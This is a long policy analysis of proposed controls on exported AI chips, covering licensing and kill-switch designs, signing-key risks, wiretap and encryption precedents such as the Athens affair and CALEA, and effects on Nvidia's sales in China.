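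Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. To use a smuggled chip, an engineer would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Attackers normally need to find only one weakness, so defenders have to protect everything. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, and for smugglers it does. But a saboteur who wants the chip to fail still has the usual advantage, because a fault in a few blocks would spoil the whole computation. One of Petrie's stated goals is to prevent misuse of the blocks against legitimate owners, and he acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

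The public key is part of the circuit, so no update can change it. A thief who copied the matching secret key could license those chips for the rest of their working lives. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the secret key, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Restarting is another weakness. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and each new licence has to match a fresh random number, so the owner cannot store spare licences. If a storm cut off a hospital's electricity and internet connection, its chips would not work after the electricity returned until the hospital reached the authoriser. Petrie suggests emergency satellite links, or carrying the licences on a storage device. He also suggests licences that last for days, which would help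 if the connection failed but the power stayed on.

| | Stop command | Firmware licence | Blocks throughout the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing key | Chipmaker or government | One or more regulators | A regulator, or several governments |
| If a thief copies it | He can stop any chip he can reach | He can license any chip | He can license any chip that uses that key |
| If the holder loses it | Chips keep running | Chips stop until new firmware arrives | Chips stop for good |
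| If the holder refuses to sign | Chips keep running | Chips stop, or slow to 1% in RAND's version | Chips stop |

### One stolen key, with one signer and with five

Suppose a million chips each need a weekly licence signed by the same regulator. A thief who copied the regulator's signing key could license every smuggled chip in China, and the regulator might not notice, because honest owners' licences would still work. If the key signed stop commands instead, the thief could shut down every chip that was online.

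If five organisations hold separate keys and a chip accepts only messages signed by three of them, a thief needs three keys to license a smuggled chip or send a stop command.

The rule also affects how easily licences can dry up. Under any *k*-of-*n* rule, a forger needs *k* keys, but the licences stop when

*n* − *k* + 1

organisations refuse to sign or lose their keys. With three of five, that number is also three. Requiring all five to sign would make forgery harder, but any one of them could then stop every chip. A rule designed only to defeat thieves could therefore make a shutdown more likely.

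To see how much the extra signers help, suppose that each key has a 2% chance of theft in a given year and that the thefts are independent. With one signer, the yearly risk of forgery is 1 in 50. With three of five, it is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000. The 2% is only an illustration, and the improvement depends heavily on independence. If all five organisations kept their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw in it might expose them all. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in hardware that was supposed to protect secrets and vouch for a computer's software.

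Petrie suggested in 2024 that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign each licence. Nobody has built a prototype of a related idea, shared control over large training runs. Ansari lists basic questions that its designers still have to answer, such as who chooses the signers and what happens when one does not respond. Dividing control among five agencies of the same government might protect a foreign owner from thieves but not from that government.

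### How intruders captured wiretapping systems

The clearest case of outsiders taking over a system built for lawful access happened in Greece. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded the Ericsson computers that connected its mobile calls. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair* (2007), explain that the upgrade included software for copying a suspect's calls to the police. Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's separate management program, which kept a list of authorised wiretaps that an auditor could compare with the taps actually running.

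In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three of Vodafone's exchanges. It altered 29 parts of the existing system and used the exchanges' built-in wiretapping function to copy calls to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister, his wife, and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. If the intruders typed six spaces after certain harmless commands, the exchange stopped logging what they did.

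The tapping went on for nearly seven months. Investigators found the software only because a faulty update in January 2005 blocked some text messages and set off an error report. Vodafone removed the software before the police could trace the intruders' phones, and a later upgrade wiped two servers' access logs. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account, nobody had established who was responsible.

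The intruders bypassed the approval system and used the wiretapping function directly, so they did not need to forge a warrant. Similarly, careful signers would not protect a chip if an attacker could change the firmware that checks their signatures. Vodafone was not using the wiretapping function when the intruders took it over. If a chipmaker shipped the same firmware everywhere and turned licensing off for exempt customers, their chips would contain a similar unused function.

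The attackers could rewrite the exchanges' software, so they might have managed to copy calls without Ericsson's built-in interception function, though it saved them a great deal of work. The exchanges also accepted changes while they were running, whereas an H100 checks the signature on its firmware before it starts, which would make this particular attack harder on a chip. Spinellis notes that Matt Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in interception attracts abuse. Steven Bellovin, who also helped write the 1997 report, agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedure, and a chip-licensing system could handle both better than Vodafone did.

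The evidence from the United States is less complete. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The campaign is known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

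That finding shows that foreign spies could reach records connected with lawful surveillance. It does not establish that they took control of the wiretapping systems and chose their own targets, as the intruders did in Greece. According to SecurityWeek, the FBI's findings suggested an interest in American surveillance programmes, but officials thought the hackers had broader aims. Officials did not yet know how many victims there were.

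### Stopping a chip and reading its secrets

Neither case involved an off-switch. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from availability (keeping a system working). Clipper put confidentiality at risk, whereas an off-switch threatens availability and can work without any access to the owner's data.

Losing the use of chips is in some ways easier to deal with than losing the secrecy of calls. Someone who stole a Clipper unit key could decrypt calls recorded years earlier, but an off-switch cannot affect work that a chip has already finished. The Greek intruders listened for months without anyone noticing, while a data centre's staff would notice dead chips within minutes. Nobody can make a leaked conversation secret again, but new licences or firmware might bring the chips back.

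However, recovery may come too late for a patient or an aircraft. A hostile government that had stolen the key to a stop command could also keep the theft secret until it used the key. It would have good reason to save the key for a war, so years without an incident would not show that the key was safe. Sending the command to a million chips would also take little more work than sending it to one, whereas spies need time to read a million companies' files.

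The outsider many foreign buyers fear is the US government, which would lawfully hold the key. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept one government having so much leverage over them. A company in Malaysia could lose the use of its chips in a trade dispute even if no one stole the key. Better security would not reassure the company, because the US government would still hold the key.

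The June 2026 amendment would direct Commerce to prioritize reducing "confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" in any enhanced mechanisms it develops. Cybersecurity normally includes availability, so this should cover the risk of someone seizing an off-switch, though not of a government stopping chips on purpose.

### California's phone locks

Smartphones have had one kind of off-switch for years. A 2014 California law required smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to have an anti-theft lock that made a stolen phone useless to anyone but its owner. The phone had to offer the lock during set-up, and the owner could decline it or reverse it later. A government agency that wanted to use the lock to cut off someone's service had to follow an existing state law that normally required a court order.

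The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill. It thought existing anti-theft products made a mandate unnecessary, and that the bill did not make clear enough who could trigger the lock. It worried that police or criminals might use the lock too.

The locks seem to have reduced theft. In February 2015 officials in three cities announced figures for the year after Apple added its Activation Lock to iPhones in September 2013. Thefts of iPhones had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts in London had fallen by half. These officials had campaigned for the locks, and other causes may have contributed. California's requirement had not yet taken effect, so the figures are evidence for the locks rather than for the law.

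In May 2014 someone hijacked the remote lock on iPhones and iPads belonging to people in Australia and demanded money to unlock them. Apple said that its service had not been breached, and the attacker had probably used stolen passwords. Each password gave the attacker control of only one person's devices, while a stolen regulator's key could be used against every chip built to accept it.

Apple has some central control over iPhones, because a phone with Activation Lock needs approval from Apple's servers after someone erases it. This is the best precedent for supporters of chip licensing, since it covers a huge number of devices and no attacker appears to have used it to lock them all. But a phone in daily use does not need Apple's approval to keep working, whereas a licensed AI chip would need approval repeatedly, even if its owner had changed nothing.

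### What a mandate would add

Chipmakers already have much of the power that critics fear. An H100 will start only if its firmware carries a valid signature, and "rollback protection" can stop the owner from returning to an older version. Nvidia could therefore sign an update that disabled the chip. Petrie's 2024 design relies on this power, using an update to add licensing to chips that customers had already bought. He warns that someone who stole the firmware-signing key, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could make altered firmware look genuine. The altered firmware could remove a licence check or stop the chip.

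Chip owners now have some protection because they normally decide when to install an update, so they can delay one they distrust or try it on a few chips first. A licensing mandate would remove much of that protection because owners would need a new licence before the old one expired.

A mandate would also create another set of keys to protect. Petrie thinks chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because fear of bad publicity might stop them from refusing a customer. Giving the decision to a regulator would address that conflict of interest, but a thief could then attack either the regulator or the chipmaker. The thief would also find a tested stopping function already in every chip, much as the Greek intruders found Ericsson's wiretapping software.

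Representative Foster's planned bill, which would require AI chips to have a licence to operate, could limit these risks by using RAND's slowdown instead of a complete halt and by letting hospitals store licences for several months. It could also require more than one organisation to approve new firmware. That rule would be worth having even without licensing, because a stolen firmware-signing key is already dangerous.

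## Whether a limited mandate stays limited

Inspections alone might satisfy the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, but some opponents worry more about what it would lead to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law saw the original bill's study of ways to modify smuggled chips as a step towards a kill switch. Clipper's critics similarly feared that a voluntary standard would lead to a ban on other encryption.

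They argue partly that a mandate is cheaper to expand than to start. The first location check requires new firmware and a network of landmark servers, but once a million chips answer those servers, a software update could add a count of operations to the same signed reply. They also argue that expansion can require fewer approvals. A new law needs both houses of Congress and normally the president, whereas an agency that already has a broad power needs only a rule or an order.

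The point about cost is weaker than it looks, because chipmakers can already sign firmware that changes what a chip does. A mandate would mainly add legal authority, so the best evidence comes from earlier mandates. A mandate can grow by covering more products or by demanding more of those already covered, and the American wiretapping law of 1994 grew in both ways.

### How the American wiretapping law grew

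Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. It requires telephone companies to build networks that allow court-ordered wiretaps, which digital switches and mobile phones had made harder. Unlike Clipper, it is compulsory and gives the government no keys.

The law exempted "information services", a category that included email. The House committee wrote in its report that the bill did not require anyone to re-engineer the internet. But another clause of the law let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extend it to any service that replaced "a substantial portion" of local telephone service, if the commission thought this was in the public interest.

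In 1999 the FCC added a location requirement for mobile carriers, which the law already covered. They had to report which antenna a phone was using at the start and end of a call. A federal appeals court upheld this requirement in 2000. It struck down four other new requirements because the FCC had not justified them properly, but the commission reinstated them in 2002 with a fuller explanation.

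In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend the mandate to broadband. The commission agreed in August 2005, reasoning that broadband had replaced part of local telephone service, since people had once reached the internet by dialling up over a telephone line. It also extended the mandate to internet calling services that could both call ordinary phones and receive calls from them. On the same day, the FCC classified telephone companies' broadband as an information service under a different law, freeing those companies from many older rules.

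The American Council on Education, which represents universities, and other groups challenged the decision, but an appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in June 2006. The majority accepted that the two laws defined their terms differently, and that a service could be partly exempt from CALEA and partly covered. The dissenting judge, Harry Edwards, thought the exemption plainly covered broadband. The FCC had extended CALEA to much of the internet eleven years after the law passed, without a vote in Congress.

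Other limits, which were flat restrictions, held. CALEA "does not authorize" law-enforcement agencies to require a specific equipment design. Carriers do not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and can undo it. From about 2010 the FBI sought a law that would also cover internet messaging, but Congress did not pass one. The limit that failed had a boundary that the regulator could redraw. Extending it put interception equipment into more networks, and the Salt Typhoon hackers later showed how attractive such networks are to spies.

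### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers, with a judge's approval, serve a "technical capability notice" on a communications company. The company must then maintain the means to carry out surveillance warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption it has applied. It is not allowed to reveal that it has received a notice.

In January 2025 the Home Office served such a notice on Apple over iCloud, its online storage service. Apple offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts nearly everything in a customer's iCloud account, including backups, so that even Apple cannot read it. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, the notice applied to iCloud users worldwide, including those who had not turned the feature on. That account comes from "assumed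 facts", a version of events the court adopted so it could hear the case in public without confirming the notice. The notice did not allow bulk surveillance, and investigators would still have needed warrants, although one warrant could name several people.

Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain in February 2025 and challenged the order in March at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. After American objections, the Home Office issued a second notice in September that covered only British users, as City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups* reported. Henrys's *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt* reports that Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026. Apple argues, among other things, that the Act gives the government no power to dictate which security features a company offers, according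 to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*.

In November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the Home Office could no longer refuse to confirm that it had served a notice. The ruling did not decide whether the notice was lawful. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reported that a final hearing should follow in 2027 and that British customers still cannot use Advanced Data Protection. Apple says it has never built a backdoor into any of its products.

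This is a weaker example of a growing mandate than CALEA, because Parliament had knowingly written a broad power into the Act. The order was also narrowed from the whole world to one country after another government objected. But the case shows how a broad power combined with secrecy can affect customers. They learned of the demand from leaks and lost a security feature, even though Apple says it never complied.

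### From location checks to licences

In November 2026, Commerce extended its chip controls by rule from shipping chips to renting them out abroad. According to CBS News, Nvidia said it would follow the rule and that it supported legislation to give such rules explicit authority in federal law. Commerce therefore seems to have acted before Congress had spelled out its power to do so.

Remote access could also push the Chip Security Act beyond location checks. The main duty in the June 2026 amendment concerns illegally diverted chips, but the assessment that Commerce would begin on the day of enactment covers chips "illegally diverted or accessed". A location check cannot detect illegal access to a rented chip, so Commerce would need to know who was using the chip, and perhaps how much computing they were doing.

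The Act would give Commerce several chances to ask for this. Commerce would have to study further mechanisms within two years of enactment, then repeat the study annually for three more years. After each study, it would have up to two years to impose new requirements. Those following the first study could come up to four years after enactment, and those following the last about seven. New requirements would apply when someone exported, re-exported or transferred a chip, so an owner who kept its existing chips where they were would not be subject to them.

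The rule of construction on kill switches would do little to prevent a usage-reporting requirement, because it concerns features that hinder a chip's operation or seriously weaken its security. A well-designed usage report would do neither, so the Act is more likely to be extended to usage reporting than to remote disablement.

The licensing bill that Representative Bill Foster plans for 2027 would come closer to disabling chips because, according to Infobae, each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill has no text yet, and Foster has not said publicly whether licences would expire, who would issue them, or whether chips inside the United States would need them too.

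Foster already wanted both location checks and licensing when he spoke to Reuters in May 2025, but the bill that Huizenga introduced ten days later made only location checks compulsory from the outset. His plan is good evidence that at least one sponsor regards location checks as incomplete, but it does little to show that they cause demands for licensing, since he wanted both from the start.

| Control | Position in early December 2026 | What it would still need |
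|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting restricted chips to Chinese companies | In force | Nothing |
| Location software for foreign neoclouds | Nvidia has announced it as a condition of sale | A starting date from Nvidia |
| Location or inventory checks for exported chips | Leaders have agreed to put them in the defence bill | Votes in both houses and the president's signature |
| Usage reports from exported chips | A prediction | Probably a Commerce rule, if the Act passes |
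| A licence that a chip must verify | Foster plans to propose it | A bill, then a new law |
| A kill switch as a condition of an export licence | A prediction | A broad reading of the 2018 export law |

Nvidia's software has moved fastest, from an optional update to a condition of some sales within a year. No law required this, although Congress was putting heavy pressure on Nvidia at the time.

### Evidence that controls can shrink

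The government abandoned Clipper, and Intel dropped the Pentium III's serial number after a year. But neither was compulsory, so buyers could refuse Clipper phones and software companies could ignore the serial number. CALEA is compulsory, and it is still in force after 32 years.

The Chip Security Act's own history is better evidence, because the bill was loosened as it was revised, mostly in less than four months. The Senate bill of May 2025 required location verification. A House draft of 15 July allowed audits and companies' own certifications instead. By the end of August, a discussion draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), had dropped workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the study.

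The August draft still required Commerce to impose any improvements that its study identified. It also let the study serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary thought appropriate. A regulator could have used that wording to justify almost anything, including switching off chips in a trade dispute. By June 2026, Commerce could choose whether to impose improvements, and the open-ended purpose was gone. The study's remaining purposes are mostly about compliance, smuggling and keeping American technology ahead.

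All of this happened before a vote, when the sponsors needed support and the industry could still block the bill. CALEA's history suggests that limits agreed before passage may not last. Congress passed a narrower law than the FBI first proposed in 1992, but the FCC later extended it.

Defeated proposals can also return. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, but Nvidia helped to remove it from the annual defence bill in 2025. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, proposed a stricter measure in 2026, and Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill.

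### Which safeguards might hold

The June 2026 amendment does not ban disablement outright, which would be the clearest protection. Its kill-switch clause uses the verb "direct", whereas CALEA's equivalent limit uses "authorize", which is much stronger because an agency cannot rely on a law that gives it no authority. Using "authorize" instead would close most of the gap within the Act. To close the rest, Congress would have to forbid Commerce to use its other export powers for the same purpose. A later Congress could repeal an outright ban, but it would have to do so openly.

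A sunset date, on which a power ends unless Congress renews it, would force a regular vote. The June text has no sunset date, so its requirements continue even after the studies stop at about five years. Sunsets can work, though slowly. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, was originally due to expire in 2005. Congress renewed it several times, ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020.

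Published specifications would let owners notice if a location check began to report something other than location. The June text requires Commerce to consult the public and propose its regulations before finalizing them, so buyers would probably learn the general rules. But it does not require anyone to publish the software or the message format. The British case suggests that published specifications would be worth having, since Apple's customers had no official way to find out what the government had demanded.

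The amendment offers only partial protection on data use. It requires Commerce to prioritise reducing confidentiality risks when it develops enhanced mechanisms, but not in the first round of checks. It also adopts the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act, which withholds from the public much of what companies submit. Neither provision restricts Commerce to using location records to find diverted chips, or stops it from passing them to an intelligence agency. Confidentiality also has a drawback. Because the terms of individual export licences are usually secret, Commerce could ask one buyer for more than its published rules require without other buyers knowing.

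The amendment is weakest on court review. It applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal law on challenging agencies in court. Companies could still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers, but the second kind of claim is very hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, was unlikely to succeed with one. Apple, by contrast, has a tribunal that can rule on whether its order was lawful, even if the ruling takes more than two years. A chipmaker that thought Commerce had misread the kill-switch clause would have a harder case than the one the universities lost against the FCC in 2006.

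## Whether chip controls would fail as encryption controls did

The last of the five lessons from the encryption fights was that buyers who dislike a control can refuse the product. Clipper is a poor test of this, because few people bought encrypted phones of any kind. The US export rules on encryption are a better test. They were compulsory, and the government gave up most of them in January 2000.

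### How the encryption export rules ended

Until 1996, American law classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. In practice the government allowed exports of weak encryption and blocked strong encryption, judging strength by the length of the key.

| Year | What American companies could readily export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Some 40-bit ciphers, after a quick review |
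| 1996 | 56-bit encryption, if the company promised to add key recovery by the end of 1998 |
| 1999 | 56-bit encryption without key recovery |
| 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a review |

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find one using about 120 computers. Netscape sold Americans a version of its browser with 128-bit keys and gave everyone else a version with 40-bit keys. The 128-bit version was so much trouble to get that most people in the United States used the 40-bit one too.

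Many browsers and websites also still supported the weak export-grade ciphers fifteen years after the law had stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick these browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

By then foreign companies had long been selling stronger products. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count didn't measure sales, but it made the rules hard to defend, since a foreign criminal could buy from a non-American seller.

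The National Research Council's 1996 report had already recommended relaxing export controls on encryption, but not ending them. It wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export, and stronger ones to be exportable to approved companies that would give the authorities decrypted information when the law required it. Software companies wanted looser rules than these, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports.

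The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed two to one in May 1999, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion over what a scientist could publish, with too few safeguards.

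The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore never became binding appellate precedent, although another appeals court also held in 2000 that source code was protected speech. It is hard to say how much the case mattered compared with the foreign products and the lobbying, because all three reached a critical point in the same year.

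### Whether buyers of AI chips have an alternative

Foreign competition is much weaker in AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. To allow for their different power, it converts each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (performance of one chip ÷ performance of an H100)

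By this measure, Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The high end of the estimate is 6%. These figures compare theoretical performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, the figure would be only about 11%. A Malaysian cloud company that wanted tens of thousands of untracked chips would therefore have trouble getting them from Huawei, whose Chinese customers want them too. Buying from AMD would not avoid tracking, because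 AMD is also American and the Chip Security Act would cover its exports.

The gap can be smaller for running a finished model, which often depends less on arithmetic speed than on how fast the chip can read its memory. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. A buyer who only runs models might accept a Huawei chip if one were available.

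Copying made encryption even harder to control. Anyone with a copy of Pretty Good Privacy could make another for free. Export rules barred sending its source code abroad electronically but allowed printed books, so supporters published the code in books and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. An H100 chip can't be copied this way. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, and China's leading chip factory packs only about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

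People could copy a method of fooling a location check. If someone published a flaw in the firmware, every smuggler could use it. A stolen key would be less widely useful, because each chip has its own. The controls could therefore fail even without foreign competition, and a regulator would need to be able to repair them quickly.

### Speech and lobbying

*Bernstein* would be of limited use to Nvidia because it concerned a scientist who wanted to publish his ideas, while a company that ships a processor to Malaysia is selling a machine. A court could accept that source code is speech and still let the government require licenses to export hardware.

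Nvidia could argue instead that an order to write location software forces it to speak. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the request, so no appeals court ruled on the argument. The argument would be harder to make against the June 2026 amendment, under which Commerce could accept an inspection instead of software. *Bernstein* would be more useful to a researcher who had found a flaw in the location check and wanted to publish it.

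Of the pressures that encryption controls faced, lobbying carries over best to chip controls. According to Eastland, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his GAIN AI Act. Such lobbying worked in 2025 but not a year later, when Nvidia was under scrutiny over smuggling.

The industry's warning about lost sales is also less persuasive than it was in the 1990s. A software company can always make another copy, so it loses a sale with every customer who leaves. But Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so it can sell the same chips to someone else. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) describes a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that November's rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year.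 Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting. That could change if supply caught up with demand.

### China's summons of Nvidia

The best-known evidence that talk of backdoors can harm sales comes from China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

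The regulator, in a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It named none of the experts and described no flaw in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

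A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to harsher action. In 2023 the same regulator reviewed the security of products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and failed them within two months. Some operators of important infrastructure then had to stop buying from Micron, and other Chinese companies became wary of it. According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia might face a similar review if the United States kept pushing for location checks.

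Reber used the Clipper comparison in a post for Nvidia to argue that Washington should not require backdoors. At least nine days later, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN used it in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* to suggest that foreigners should worry about American chips.

Its account is unreliable. It states that the government wanted Clipper in "all electronic devices", although the scheme was voluntary and mainly for telephones. It also states that the Chip Security Act includes a remote kill switch, but the 2025 bill ordered only a study that might have led to one. The article's concern does have some basis, because Reuters had just reported that US authorities were hiding trackers in some shipments of servers that they thought might end up in China. A buyer who had read that report could reasonably doubt that every American tracking measure would be public.

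### Why Nvidia's Chinese sales fell

After the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, most strongly for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the internet regulator told companies to cancel their orders for another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, which several had planned to buy in the tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). In November Nvidia said that large Chinese orders had "never materialised" that quarter and blamed geopolitics and competition, as Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference* reported.

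American export licensing had already done much of this damage, so fear of backdoors explains only part of it. Washington had banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, and it blocked even the H20 from April to July 2025. Chinese companies used those months to test chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon, according to Fudzilla.

Beijing also wanted them to buy Chinese chips. CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?* mentions an August 2025 order that publicly owned data centres get at least half their chips from Chinese producers. When Washington agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 that December, Chinese officials considered requiring buyers to take a set proportion of domestic chips with each purchase, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). A quota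 gives Chinese chipmakers customers but does not make the remaining American chips in a data centre any safer.

Wounded pride may also have contributed. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, citing the Financial Times, says regulators found remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "insulting". He had said the United States wanted China to keep using its fourth-best AI chip.

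Chinese companies themselves do not seem to have been deterred from buying Nvidia chips. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On the unofficial market, the price of an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, or about $110,000 per chip. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card. Companies would be unlikely to pay three times as much for chips they expected Washington to spy on or switch off.

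The government's own conduct is harder to interpret. A real security concern would explain its stricter advice for official work. But the government also let several large internet companies import about 10,000 H200s each, which suggests it considered the risk tolerable for some of the country's most valuable AI projects.

Market figures cannot separate these causes. The research firm IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose to 572,000. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, attribute the shift to American export controls and Beijing's support for domestic chips, and do not mention backdoors. Estimates of how far Nvidia has fallen also differ. IDC puts its share at 34%, but the investment bank Bernstein had forecast 8% for the year, and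 Huang said in May that it was zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. IDC did not say whether its count included smuggled chips.

Fear of backdoors was therefore probably a minor cause of the lost sales, and partly an excuse for a policy that Beijing already favoured. But even a bill that had not passed gave the regulator a pretext. A law would give it a better one, because Nvidia could still deny that anyone could control its chips remotely, but could no longer deny that some of them reported their location.

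Moreover, the Act's location checks are meant for customers in places like Malaysia and Indonesia, not China. Companies in those countries have less reason than Chinese officials to fear American spies, and no government there is making an effort on China's scale to replace Nvidia with a national champion.

### Whether verified chips would sell better

Supporters of the Act predict it would increase sales in those countries. In March 2026 its lead sponsors wrote to Lutnick that new ways to prevent diversion would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets", according to Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026). They reason that an official who fears a Malaysian buyer will resell its chips to China may refuse a licence or approve only a small order. If the official could check on the chips later, a larger order would look less risky.

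The six companies that wrote to congressional leaders on 18 June made the same case, predicting larger deals and access to new markets. But NBC News describes them as specialists in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology, so a law requiring tracking could bring them business. One of them, GeoComply, checks that customers of Amazon Prime Video, the betting company FanDuel and the BBC are in places where those services may operate. It knows a lot about verifying locations, but it is not a neutral judge of how many chips Nvidia would sell.

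The government offered exporters this kind of bargain in 1996, when it tied easier export of 56-bit encryption to key recovery. Some companies accepted, but the products never caught on. Key recovery made encryption worse for the customer, who could buy something better from a foreign company. A location check harms the customer much less, and the customer has few foreign chips to buy instead, so the bargain is more likely to work now.

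It also depends on Commerce approving licences sooner in return for chip verification. The June 2026 amendment would require companies to verify their chips without obliging Commerce to speed up approvals.

### What sales evidence would settle it

Nvidia's total revenue would not show who was right while its chips are scarce. If a cloud company cancelled an order in protest, Nvidia would sell those chips to the next customer in the queue. Faster licences would also add little to revenue, because Nvidia could not fill the extra orders.

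Cancellations would be more revealing, and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds offers a way to study them. Suppose that neoclouds and other foreign customers both cancelled 5% of their orders each quarter before the requirement, and that afterwards neoclouds cancelled 11% and the others 8%. The rise common to both groups, three percentage points, probably has some other cause. The requirement would account for at most the remaining

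(11 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 3 percentage points

Even this comparison could mislead, because Commerce's rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies took effect in the same month. Neoclouds with many Chinese customers might cancel because they had lost those customers, not because they objected to the software. A fair test would compare only neoclouds that had few Chinese customers before the rule.

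Resale prices would also help show whether buyers distrust tracked chips. If they do, they should pay less for an H200 enrolled in Fleet Intelligence than for an identical one that isn't, although smugglers would also prefer unenrolled chips and might push up their price. If cloud companies outside China ordered more Huawei chips, that would be stronger evidence of lost trust, provided Huawei had chips to spare.

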